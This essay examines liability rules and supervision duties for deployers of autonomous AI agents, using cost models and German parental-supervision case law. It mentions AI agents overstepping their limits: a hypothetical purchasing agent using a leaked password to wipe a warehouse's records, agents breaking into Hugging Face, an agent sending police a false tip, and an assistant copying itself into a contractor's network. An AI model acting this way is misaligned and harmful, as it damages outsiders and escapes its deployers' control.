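# What supervision duties deployers of autonomous AI agents should owe

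## Who can be made to pay when an AI agent harms an outsider

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a company's ordering software, without a person approving each step. Firms use agents to buy supplies, write software and answer customers, and these agents can harm people who never dealt with the firm. Legal systems have several rules for deciding who bears the loss. Judges and legislators made most of these rules for people, animals and machines, and how they apply to AI agents is unsettled.

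Take a distributor of building supplies that buys an agent product and sets it to work on purchasing. The agent's instructions are to compare the prices of twelve approved suppliers and place orders of up to $5,000. One night no approved supplier lists a certain valve. The agent searches more widely, comes upon the maintenance page of a small warehouse company, logs in with a leaked password and runs a command that wipes the warehouse's order records. The warehouse loses three days' trade, worth $80,000. It has never heard of the distributor. (Legal systems differ on whether wiped records and lost trade are damage that a court will compensate; assume that they are.)

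The distributor is the deployer, the firm that puts an agent to work and sets its task and permissions. Some statutes use the term "operator" for the deployer. The developer is the company that trained the model or built the agent product. The warehouse is an outsider because the agent harmed it and it has no contract with the deployer. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when agents it was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts the episode.

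The warehouse cannot sue the agent. Current law treats AI agents as tools, much like older software. According to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), changing that would require a definition of the agent's legal capacity, an estate from which it could pay, and a human to represent it. The estate is a problem because a purchasing agent earns nothing of its own. The money would have to come from the distributor or the developer, and the warehouse could collect only as much as one of them had put in.

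Damages would not deter the agent either. A firm that pays damages takes more care next time because it wants to keep its money, but the agent has no money to lose. An award changes how the agent behaves only if someone at the distributor or the developer responds by narrowing the agent's permissions or retraining the model.

A court can still attach consequences to what an agent does. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, whose paper the law firm Jones Walker summarises, separate the question of whether an AI system is a legal person from the question of who its behaviour is attributed to. Its behaviour can be attributed to someone even if the system is not a legal person. The trade publication PYMNTS expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct.

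### Four rules for one accident

The warehouse bears its own loss unless a liability rule makes someone else pay. This is the default in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract.

Under negligence law, the distributor must pay only if the warehouse proves that the distributor took less than reasonable care and that this caused the damage. One way to define "reasonable care" is the Learned Hand test, which *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) applies to AI. Under this test, a firm was negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the chance of an accident, and L is the loss. Suppose a filter that lets the agent reach only the twelve suppliers' websites costs $2,000 a year and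 cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 6% to 1%. The filter saves an expected 0.05 × $80,000 = $4,000 a year, so a distributor without it was negligent. If it lowered the chance by only one percentage point, it would save an expected $800, so the distributor would not be negligent for leaving it out and the warehouse would bear its own loss.

Under strict liability the filter doesn't matter, because the distributor pays however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions is liable if the animal hurts anyone, whatever precautions the owner took. The warehouse still has to show that this agent wiped its records, which may take some tracing.

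Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong. If a human purchasing clerk had broken into the warehouse's system in the course of the job, the distributor would in many countries owe the $80,000 even if it was not at fault. In some circumstances it would owe the money even if it had forbidden the clerk to do this. But the rule requires a wrongdoer, and a tool cannot commit a wrong, so a court or legislature would have to extend the rule to AI agents by analogy. Herbosch thinks the discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents is misplaced.

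Srinivasan (2026) sees a different obstacle in American doctrine, which she says requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. She argues that the chain of authority breaks when one company's agent calls on another company's agent on its own initiative. She probably overstates the requirement, since employers often have to pay for harm from acts they never authorised. But chains of agents still pose a problem, because a deployer may not know which other agents did part of its work. A California statute bars the excuse that the AI did it but, as Srinivasan notes, does not settle which of several companies loses that excuse.

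Under the due-care defence, once the warehouse has shown that the agent did the damage, the distributor is presumed liable unless it proves that it took proper care in selecting and supervising the agent. Lawyers also call this defence exoneration or exculpation, and versions of it have applied to parents and employers in several countries for more than a century. In the example, the distributor would bring evidence of why it chose this product, what it had allowed the agent to do and who or what was monitoring it that night. If the court accepts the evidence, the distributor is not liable and the warehouse bears its own loss.

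All four rules depend on the warehouse being able to find the deployer. Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain, three Harvard researchers whose work Farrar describes, classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them, as medieval English law did with dogs, foxes and wolves. The distributor's agent has an owner, so it counts as a kind of dog. Changing what owners must prove has no effect on "wolves", which are dangerous systems with no accountable person behind them.

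### Who has to prove it

Negligence and the due-care defence can share one standard of care. A court could make the same calculation about the filter under either, and it would reach the same result where the facts are clear. The results differ when the evidence does not settle whether the distributor was careful.

| What the evidence shows about the deployer | Negligence | Due-care defence | Strict liability |
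|---|---|---|---|
| It supervised properly | Outsider bears the loss | Outsider bears the loss | Deployer pays |
| It did not supervise properly | Deployer pays | Deployer pays | Deployer pays |
| The evidence does not settle it | Outsider bears the loss | Deployer pays | Deployer pays |

How much the bottom row matters depends on who has the evidence. To prove carelessness, the warehouse must find out what instructions the agent had, which websites it could reach, whether an alert went off and whether anyone read it. The distributor has this information or can get it. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, lists the records American firms will need if the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, looks into their agents: who authorised the task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced. The warehouse has none of these records,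 only a wiped database and perhaps an internet address.

The records would not always be enough, either. Even a good agent makes mistakes, and Herbosch points out that it may be unclear whether an accident came from careless use or would have happened to a diligent user as well. The think tank interface makes a similar point about showing that a harm was preventable. Weinstock describes a person giving a task to one agent that spreads the work over thousands of specialised subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. If cases like that become common, a large share of disputes will fall in the bottom row, and their outcome will depend on who bears the burden of proof.

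Court procedure closes part of the gap. An American claimant can demand the other side's documents before trial, while a German one has much weaker means of doing so. But claimants can only obtain documents that exist, so under negligence a distributor that logged nothing may be better off than one that logged its own mistakes. Under a due-care defence, the distributor has to prove that it took care, so it loses if it has no records.

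The European Union considered but did not adopt a milder remedy, a presumption of causality. Herbosch explains that a victim who had shown fault and harm would not have had to prove that the fault caused the harm. This would have helped the warehouse with the last step of its case, but it would still have had to prove fault, the step that depends most on the distributor's files.

Shifting the burden of proof will leave some careful firms liable because they cannot prove their care. A small distributor may find that the logs it needs are held by the developer, or by the owner of a subagent it did not know it was using. It would then have to pay as if it had been careless, which for that firm would amount to strict liability. Whether this is an injustice or a reason to buy only agents that keep good records depends largely on whether small firms can afford such records.

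### What there is to prove

Under the defence, supervision means constraining, monitoring and auditing an agent. Constraining an agent means setting limits, before it starts, on what it can do. The filter is a constraint, and it would have stopped the login at the warehouse whatever the agent's goal was.

Monitoring means watching the agent while it acts. A second program could read each of the purchasing agent's steps and halt it as soon as it entered a password that the distributor had never issued. This protects the warehouse only if the program halts the agent before it runs the destructive command, so a monitor that can cut the connection is much more useful than one that sends an email for someone to read in the morning.

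Auditing means checking records and controls afterwards, for instance by searching the logs each month for connections to unapproved sites. It happens too late to protect the first warehouse but may protect the second. According to Kahn, Anthropic seems to have learned only by searching old logs that one of its internal agents had, months earlier, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

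A deployer could go further and have a person verify everything the agent produces. Herbosch observes that this could in theory avoid the damage, but would also take away much of the agent's usefulness. Verification is also technically limited when nobody can tell how an agent reached a result. A person can then only check the result by some other means, if there is one, and a correct result does not show that the agent got there for the right reasons. A legal duty to supervise therefore cannot demand certainty, and some accidents will happen even when deployers do everything the duty requires.

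The outsider receives no compensation for those accidents. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. The same doubt applies to the due-care defence, which improves the warehouse's chances when the evidence is poor but not when the distributor has good evidence.

### Why contracts do not reach the warehouse

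Many losses from AI agents never raise these questions, because the people involved have a contract. One of Herbosch's examples is a client who uses an AI tool in place of a lawyer. The client chose the tool and could read the warnings and weigh the saving against the risk. A deployer and its customers can also agree on refunds, on caps, or on which decisions a person must approve, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. These agreements are often lopsided, and one side usually knows more than the other, but they give a court something to enforce.

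The warehouse had not agreed to anything, and neither had the cyclist in another of Herbosch's examples, who is hit by a semi-autonomous car without knowing that it had any AI in it. Leaving losses with victims is sometimes defensible because it gives them a reason to avoid harm, but nobody can avoid an agent they do not know about. A firm can secure its own login page, but it cannot negotiate with every company whose agent might find that page.

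Contracts affect who finally bears the loss. The developer may have promised to cover certain losses for the distributor, or the distributor may have signed a clause that rules this out. A liability cap agreed between the two generally does not limit what the warehouse can claim. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that when an agent enters third parties' systems on its own, a claimant may argue that the vendor failed to warn deployers of a foreseeable risk.

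### Developer or deployer

In October 2026, American officials and experts were still disputing whether the company that builds an agent or the company that runs it should pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, favoured holding developers financially responsible under existing liability law. Bessent had told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He had also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in, according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. That case does not settle which company should pay, because OpenAI both built and ran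 the agents.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, compared an agent to a tool that someone tells to do something, which seems to place responsibility on whoever gave the instruction. Members of Congress were also divided. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would apply to both operators and developers of agents after hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's proposal concerns suits by third parties against developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

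Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the division of responsibility between AI companies and users was unsettled. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable under current law. In December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps, especially for developers.

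Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *AI Agents & Liability*, raise two questions about applying fault-based law to agents: who is best able to prevent the harm, and what a reasonable duty of care is. In the warehouse case, the first question has two answers, because the developer could have trained the model not to use strangers' passwords and the distributor could have installed the filter. Herbosch places the main responsibility on developers and would increase the user's share with the user's capacity to make an informed decision. But the distributor alone chose the task, the spending limit and the websites the agent could reach, so it is hard to see how it could owe the warehouse nothing, whatever the developer owes. That leaves open whether proof of proper supervision should free a deployer from paying an outsider, and what the deployer must have done to prove it.

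## How each liability rule changes spending on supervision

A deployer decides how much to spend on supervising an agent before it knows whether the agent will ever harm anyone. The liability rule affects that decision through what the firm expects to pay later. Economists study this with a simple model of accidents, in which the best level of care is the one that makes the cost of care plus the expected harm as small as possible. If x is yearly spending on supervision, p(x) is the yearly chance of an accident at that level of spending and L is the loss, the aim is to minimise

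x + p(x) × L

Deployers should increase spending on supervision until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, counting losses equally no matter who bears them. This is the Learned Hand test applied to one precaution at a time.

Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 2% yearly chance of causing an outsider a $5 million loss. The firm deploying it can limit the agent's permissions, then add monitoring, then an outside audit. These figures are invented to show how the rules differ.

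| Supervision | Yearly cost | Chance of the loss | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Limits | $10,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Limits and monitoring | $30,000 | 0.4% | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Limits, monitoring and audit | $45,000 | 0.2% | $10,000 | $55,000 |

Limits cost $10,000 and reduce expected harm by $50,000. Monitoring costs another $20,000 and reduces expected harm by a further $30,000. The audit also makes accidents rarer, but it costs $15,000 and reduces expected harm by only $10,000. Limits plus monitoring is therefore the best combination, with a net saving of $50,000.

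### A firm that can pay and that victims can find

Under strict liability the firm pays for its supervision and for every accident, so the last column of the table shows its expected yearly cost. The firm chooses limits plus monitoring because that option has the lowest expected cost, $50,000. The court doesn't have to know anything about monitors or audits.

Now suppose a firm is not liable if it proves it had both limits and monitoring. It pays $30,000 for supervision and nothing for accidents. With limits alone it would have no defence and would face $60,000, and with the audit it would pay $45,000 for no extra legal protection. So it too chooses limits plus monitoring, and outsiders bear the remaining $20,000 of expected harm. Adding the monitor saves the firm $30,000 under the defence but only $10,000 under strict liability. Most of the results in favour of the defence come from this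 difference.

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) is the standard comparison of strict liability with a fault-based rule. It assumes that firms care only about average costs, that legal proceedings are free and that courts can tell exactly how careful someone was. Given that last assumption, it makes no difference who has to prove care, so the paper's results for negligence also apply to the due-care defence.

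Real courts cannot always tell whether a firm was careless, and when they can't, the burden of proof affects what firms spend. Suppose outsiders can prove carelessness in only 35% of the cases where it occurred. Under negligence, a firm that uses limits but no monitor expects to pay $10,000 + 0.35 × $50,000 = $27,500, so it saves money by leaving out the monitor. Under the due-care defence, the same firm expects to pay $60,000, so it installs the monitor.

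The defence also requires a court to determine the best supervision, which for AI agents may differ from firm to firm. If the firm ran ten copies of the agent, and the same limits, monitor and audit covered all ten at no extra cost, expected harm under limits and monitoring would be $200,000. The audit would halve it for $15,000. A strictly liable firm would buy the audit, but a firm whose defence required only limits and monitoring would not, because the court had set that standard for a single agent.

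### Whether to run the agent at all

So far the two rules have produced the same supervision of a single agent, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to deploy it. Suppose the deployment is worth $40,000 a year to the firm before it pays for supervision or accidents. Even with the best supervision, the full cost is $50,000, made up of $30,000 for supervision and $20,000 in expected harm to outsiders. The deployment therefore makes society $10,000 worse off. A strictly liable firm would bear that loss itself, so it does not deploy. A firm with the defence pays only for supervision, so it deploys and keeps $10,000, while outsiders bear the expected harm.

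The activity level is how much of a risky activity people do, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Shavell gives the example of a driver who always takes due care. Under negligence, that driver never pays for an accident and so may go out on a whim, even though each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, the driver goes out only when the trip is worth more than the expected harm.

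The same thing happens through prices when a firm sells its agents' services. If the agent handles 10,000 orders a year for customers, supervision and accidents add $5 to the firm's cost per order under strict liability and $3 under the defence. Under the defence, customers place too many orders because the price leaves out the $2 per order that strangers bear.

Courts could try to fix this by asking whether the firm should have run the agent so much. Shavell doubts they could, since they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. A court might manage the obvious cases, such as a task that no sensible firm would give to an agent, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a distributor should run forty agents or sixty. Shavell adds that the problem affects everything the standard leaves out, such as research into safety technology.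 A deployer that needs only an accepted monitor for its defence gains little by paying to invent a better one.

A stricter standard would help somewhat. Shavell shows that when courts cannot control the activity level, they should usually require more care than would otherwise be best. If the defence also required the audit, complying would cost $45,000 and the $40,000 deployment would no longer be profitable. But every firm with a deployment worth more than $45,000 would then buy an audit that costs $5,000 more than it saves, and deployments worth between $45,000 and $50,000 would still go ahead when they should not.

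The defence also distorts the choice between agents and employees where employers are strictly liable for their employees' wrongs. Suppose a human clerk would do the same work with the same 0.4% chance a year of wrongfully causing the loss. The firm would bear $20,000 a year in expected liability for the clerk but none for a properly supervised agent, so it would have a financial incentive to replace the clerk even though outsiders would be no safer.

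The legal scholar Alan Sykes proposed a test for deciding which harms an employer should be liable for. As *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes it, an enterprise fully causes a harm if closing the enterprise would eliminate the chance of the harm, and partly causes it if closing the enterprise would only reduce that chance. By this test, a deployer's activity caused the wiped warehouse records, because without the deployment no agent would have been searching for a valve. The test is harder to apply when several firms' agents are probing the same weak server and one of the others would probably have got in anyway.

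The activity-level argument for strict liability is weaker if agents benefit people who don't pay for them. Herbosch counts these external benefits among the few features that set AI apart from ordinary products. If the $40,000 deployment also gave other people $15,000 of benefit, its total value would be $55,000, and strict liability would stop a deployment worth having. Whether a typical purchasing or coding agent has such benefits is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs by use.

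Victims' behaviour also matters. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right activity level, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. He thinks strict liability suits distinctive, risky activities whose victims are going about ordinary life. Keeping order records on a computer is an ordinary business activity. The warehouse could have changed its leaked password, but a court can account for such carelessness by reducing or refusing damages.

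American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. For AI agents, that requirement would have the odd effect of making strict liability harder to obtain as more firms used them and total harm grew.

### Firms that cannot pay

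Everything so far assumes that the firm can pay $5 million. A firm with assets of $2.5 million can lose only that much, which is half of the victim's loss. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $50,000 with no supervision, $35,000 with limits and $40,000 with limits and monitoring, so it adopts only limits. Under the defence, its expected cost is still $35,000 with limits alone but falls to $30,000 with limits and monitoring, so it adopts both.

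*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) proves in general that firms start taking full care at a lower level of assets under a fault-based rule than under strict liability. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Under strict liability, more care only lowers its chance of losing those assets, but under a fault-based rule, proper care removes its liability altogether.

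In the example, the firm takes full care once its assets reach about $2 million under the defence, or about $3.3 million under strict liability. Below $2 million, supervision is equally inadequate under both rules, and below $1 million the firm buys none. The defence therefore improves supervision only for firms between the two thresholds. Strict liability can also fail to limit these firms' activity level. With $2.5 million of assets and a deployment worth $40,000, the strictly liable firm expects to pay only $35,000, so it deploys without the monitor.

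Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't use up the firm's money. This assumption is a poor fit for supervising agents, which mostly means buying software and paying people. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the ranking of the rules can reverse when care costs money. Victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on care, so that spending changes what the firm has at stake. In the example, $30,000 is a small part of $2.5 million, so the effect is tiny and the firm makes the same choices. The effect could matter for a start-up that would have to spend much of its capital on monitoring.

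Another assumption is that a company's assets are fixed. A large company can put its agents into a subsidiary with little money, and Shavell notes that modern American state law typically sets no minimum capital for a new corporation. If the parent escapes liability, neither rule does much to encourage supervision. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. Most convicted organisations in that period were closely held firms, so the share among companies running AI agents may be quite different.

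Vicarious liability is partly a response to the same problem among employees. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) gives the standard case: employees who cannot pay take too little care, and the employer can both pay and control them. The argument for making someone else pay is stronger for AI agents, because they have no assets at all. Shifting liability works only if the party held liable has money, which is why Shavell recommends extending it to others who have assets and some control over the injurer. For agents, the obvious candidate is the developer. Compulsory insurance is another remedy, though Shavell warns that it can reduce care if insurers cannot observe what the firm does.

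### Monitoring that exposes the firm

Suppose outsiders trace only 60% of the harm to the firm if it doesn't monitor the agent, but 100% if it does, because monitoring produces logs of what the agent did.

Under strict liability, limits alone now cost the firm $10,000 + 0.6 × $50,000 = $40,000. Limits plus monitoring still cost $50,000, because outsiders can now trace every remaining accident. The firm therefore leaves out the monitor, even though adding it would lower the total cost to everyone by $10,000. Under the defence, the firm pays $40,000 with limits alone and $30,000 with limits and monitoring, so it chooses the monitor. Full tracing doesn't add to its liability because it owes nothing for the accidents its own records reveal.

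Poor tracing would discourage the strictly liable firm from buying the monitor even if the logs didn't make harm easier to trace. If the tracing rate stayed at 60%, monitoring would reduce the firm's expected liability by $18,000, which is less than the monitor's $20,000 price. The logs add $8,000 to its expected liability, which raises the net loss from monitoring from $2,000 to $10,000.

Arlen and Kraakman call this the perverse effect of strict liability and give a starker example with employees. Without monitoring, five employees commit a wrong and the authorities have a one in five chance of catching each, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three commit it, but the authorities have a one in two chance of catching each, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. No fine is large enough to make the firm monitor, because a larger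 fine only increases what the firm loses by monitoring.

Larger damages don't solve the problem in the agent example either. If a court awarded a fixed sum above the actual loss, the firm would stay with limits alone until the sum reached $8.75 million. Above that, it would add both monitoring and the audit, which is more supervision than the risk justifies. No fixed sum would make it choose limits plus monitoring. This fits Arlen and Kraakman's general finding that penalties high enough to induce good monitoring also lead firms to overspend on other precautions and produce too little.

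They had good reason to take the exposure seriously, because American prosecutors had used the trading firm Princeton Newport's own records and taped phone calls as evidence against it. An AI deployer's logs can expose it in the same way. Anthropic found in old logs that one of its agents had sent the police a false tip, which outsiders might never have traced to the company. Strict liability gives a firm a financial reason to keep quiet about such a discovery, and a reason not to search its logs. The defence removes these reasons only for a firm that had met the standard, unless reporting what it finds is itself one of the duties.

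Arlen and Kraakman model employees who choose to break the law and may be deterred by the prospect of punishment. They distinguish preventive measures, which make a wrong harder to commit, from policing measures, which make it easier to detect. They find that strict liability usually works better for prevention, because the firm knows its own business, and that duties work better for policing. A monitor that halts an agent before it runs a destructive command is a preventive measure, and the log it leaves is a policing measure. The case for a duty is therefore strongest for logs, audits and reports, and weaker for permission limits, although a single product may do all of these jobs.

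They also argue that duties make a firm's threats credible. Employees may doubt that a strictly liable firm will listen to the tapes, since listening costs money and can only reveal more liability. This argument applies poorly to AI agents, which don't lose wages or go to prison. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that capable agents would respond to sanctions that obstruct their goals. If they are right, the argument may apply to agents too, but today's deployers supervise agents mainly by blocking and correcting the agents' actions.

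The article also explains why complete tracing is unrealistic. In its opening example, a household assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and they connect the home to a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that apparently approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a legal entity that AI agents run and identifiable humans own, with a digital certificate attached to every official act. That would help outsiders trace harm to an owner. But if the owner pays only when it could reasonably have averted the harm, an A-corp with little money would be judgment-proof, like any other company that can't pay damages.

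Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that tracing and payment are separate problems. Higher damages can make up for accidents that nobody traces, but not for damages that a firm cannot pay. When both problems are present, the defence can fail too. A firm with $2.5 million of assets and a 60% chance of being traced after an accident expects to pay $25,000 with limits alone. Qualifying for the defence would cost it $30,000, so it leaves out the monitor under either rule.

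The exposure also depends on who keeps the records. If the model's developer or the platform logs every action and outsiders can obtain those logs, the deployer's own monitoring no longer makes the deployer easier to trace, and this objection to strict liability mostly disappears. Requiring someone other than the deployer to keep logs might then be a simpler remedy than a defence.

### What a court will accept

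The results in favour of the defence assume that the court can recognise real supervision. Suppose a firm can satisfy the defence with a $5,000 paper programme: a policy document, a training certificate and a form that somebody signs each month. The programme doesn't change what the agent does, so expected harm stays at $100,000. The firm pays $5,000 instead of the $30,000 that real supervision would cost. The total cost of the programme and the harm is $105,000, which is more than twice the $50,000 under strict liability and $5,000 more than with no liability rule.

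A paper programme can be cheaper than real supervision even if courts sometimes see through it. For a firm choosing between the two, paper is cheaper once the chance that a court accepts it exceeds 75%. For the firm with $2.5 million of assets, which has less to lose if the court rejects the programme, the threshold is 50%. So the firms for which the defence looked most useful are also the ones most tempted to comply only on paper. The evidence from harassment and bribery law bears on how often courts have accepted such programmes.

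A different problem is that honest firms may not know what a court will require. Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that this uncertainty can lead firms to take too much or too little care, even if courts are right on average. A firm may take extra care to reduce the chance that a court finds it at fault. It may also take less, because it might escape liability despite poor supervision or have to pay despite good supervision.

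Both effects can appear in the example. Suppose a court would find fault half the time if the firm used limits alone and 30% of the time if it added monitoring. The firm expects to pay $35,000 with limits alone and $36,000 with both, so it leaves out monitoring. Now suppose a stricter court would always find fault with limits alone, 80% of the time with limits and monitoring, and never if the firm also added an audit. The firm then expects to pay $46,000 with limits and monitoring and $45,000 with all three, so it buys the audit even though the audit isn't worth its price.

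A firm has to guess at the standard under the defence, but not under strict liability. Agents are changing so quickly that a decision about one year's monitoring may be little guide to the next year's. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that uncertainty may change a firm's compliance only slightly but still reduce its profits noticeably, which they use to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. Deployers will probably ask for a checklist, which would make the standard more certain but also easier to satisfy on paper.

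Courts can check some precautions more easily than others. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish durable precautions, such as a lock or a tape recorder, from continuing human effort, which a court can hardly reconstruct afterwards. A permission limit that the agent's software enforces and a log that nobody can edit are both durable. It is much harder to establish whether the employee reading the alerts was paying attention in the relevant week, so a defence that depends on this will produce more mistakes.

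### Combining a duty with strict liability

Arlen and Kraakman recommend combining liability rules in many cases. Under what they call composite liability, the firm always pays for the harm, and pays more if it failed to monitor, investigate or report. The extra penalty encourages monitoring, while the payment owed even after good policing encourages the firm to prevent harm and limit how much of the risky activity it does. The 1991 American sentencing guidelines for organisations similarly lowered fines for firms that had carried out certain compliance duties, but Arlen and Kraakman considered the guidelines' incentives inadequate.

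Their formula divides the harm by the probability that the firm is caught. In the tracing example, a firm with proper monitoring would pay $5 million per accident, and a firm without it would pay $5 million ÷ 0.6, or about $8.3 million. Limits alone would then cost $60,000 a year, and limits plus monitoring would cost $50,000, so the firm would install the monitor and wouldn't deploy an agent worth only $40,000. The outsider receives compensation whether or not the supervision was good. The extra $3.3 million could go to the state so that victims don't receive a windfall.

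This needs more information than either simple rule. A court must judge the firm's monitoring and also estimate how much harm goes untraced, which nobody can observe. Arlen and Kraakman considered two alternatives that courts could apply with less information. The first is to stop claimants from using a firm's own monitoring records against it. At least eighteen American states had some form of this privilege for environmental audits by the end of 1996. For AI agents, the privilege would deprive the warehouse of the evidence it most needs. The second is to reduce the penalty as the chance of detection rises, without asking whether the firm monitored well. That works if others can see that the firm monitors, but it gives the firm little reason to report a wrong that only it has found.

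The effect of a composite rule still depends on the firm's assets. The firm with $2.5 million cannot pay $5 million, so the threat of $8.3 million gives it no further incentive, and it adopts limits without monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government inspect such firms' monitoring before anything goes wrong and fine those that fall short. Limits alone cost this firm $25,000 a year, and limits plus monitoring cost it $40,000. If it were certain to be fined for having no monitor, a fine of a little over $15,000 a year, which the firm could afford, would be enough to make it add one.

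## Parents who can clear themselves by proving supervision

German parents have had a due-care defence since the Civil Code came into force in 1900. Section 832 applies to anyone legally obliged to supervise a child, or a person who needs supervision because of a mental or physical condition. If the supervised person unlawfully harms someone, the supervisor must pay unless he or she proves that the supervision was proper or that the harm would have happened even with proper supervision. The same rule applies to people who take on supervision by contract, such as childminders.

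The victim has to show only that the child unlawfully caused the damage. In LG Ingolstadt's *Grenzen der Aufsichtspflicht bei 7-jähriger Radfahrerin* (2024), a woman claimed €5,720 in a regional court after a seven-year-old girl rode a bicycle into the woman's car. The girl's father had to prove that he had supervised her properly.

Whether the child has to pay depends mostly on age. According to Landeshauptstadt München's *Elterliche Aufsichtspflicht*, a city leaflet for parents, children under seven are never liable. Children aged seven to seventeen are liable if they were mature enough to see that they would cause damage, but liability for damage in road traffic starts at ten. So when the parents' defence succeeds, either the child or the victim bears the loss. In a case summarised by the accident insurers' association DGUV, the court cleared the parents of an eight-year-old who had cycled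 for some time while looking behind her, but she had to pay €6,000 for pain and suffering. In a case described in Amtsgericht München's press release *Kinderkratzer am Auto* (2018), the owner of a parked car got none of the €1,468 he claimed from a seven-year-old who had scratched it with the handlebar of a scooter.

### How closely a German parent must watch

German courts judge supervision case by case rather than against a fixed list of measures. They ask what sensible parents would have done in the particular situation, given the child's age, peculiarities and character, and what is reasonable to expect of the parents. Parents must supervise more closely when the danger is greater.

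Toddlers need watching all the time. *Aufsichtspflichtverletzung* (2021), a decision of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, concerned a child of almost three whose parents had sat down with friends and relatives at a riding tournament. The child wandered off unnoticed and climbed into an open horse trailer, where a horse kicked it in the head. Section 832 did not apply because the dispute was about harm to the child, but the court applied the same test of what sensible parents would do. It agreed with the lower courts that these parents should have kept the child right beside them. The parents had given more than one account of events, but the court did not need to choose between them because the supervision fell short on any of them. The court also held that neither parent could simply rely on the other to be watching when the two had not agreed on it.

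Children get some freedom from about the age of four, with regular checks at short intervals. The Bundesgerichtshof applied this idea in March 2009 in two cases about children who had scratched parked cars, one aged five (VI ZR 51/08) and the other seven (VI ZR 199/08). A five-year-old who has not caused trouble before may play outdoors, at a playground for instance, if someone checks on them every 15 to 30 minutes. A normally developed child of seven or eight may play outdoors without supervision, even where the parents could not step in at once. The parents must have a general idea of what the child is doing, and must watch more closely if they have a specific reason to. The court thought children would not learn to deal with danger if their parents had to follow every step.

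Parents therefore have to prove much more if their child is five than if the child is seven. If the child scratches a car, the five-year-old's parents need evidence of when they last checked, while the seven-year-old's parents need to show only that they knew roughly what the child was doing. Neither standard protects the car very well, since a child can scratch one in much less than 15 minutes. The courts accept some damage because closer supervision has drawbacks, including less independence for the child.

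Munich's leaflet advises parents to check on a child every 10 to 15 minutes until the child turns six, more often than the court required. The city may also have been thinking of the child's own safety. But people who have to guess at a standard often do more than it requires, as Craswell and Calfee's model predicts for some firms.

### The thirteen-year-old's computer

The fullest discussion of rules, technical limits and checks comes from the Bundesgerichtshof's *Morpheus* (2012). Four record companies sued a married couple whose 13-year-old son had offered songs on file-sharing networks. In January 2007 the companies' investigators had found 1,147 audio files on offer from the family's internet address. Police later seized the boy's computer, a twelfth-birthday present from his parents, and found two file-sharing programs on it. The companies claimed €200 for each of 15 recordings, or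 €3,000, plus €2,380.80 in legal costs.

The parents said that they had repeatedly discussed illegal downloads with their children and had forbidden such downloads. They also said that the computer had a firewall and a security program, which was locked with an administrator's password and set to block new software, and that the father checked the computer every month.

The Cologne Court of Appeal thought the parents had probably set proper rules but did not believe they had enforced them. The court reasoned that if the boy could install file-sharing software, the firewall could not have been set up properly. He had installed it in early October 2006 and its icons were visible on the desktop, so a father who checked every month should have found it before the end of January. The inference is hard to fault. But a defendant who describes controls to a court that expects them to work risks having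 the incident itself treated as evidence that they didn't.

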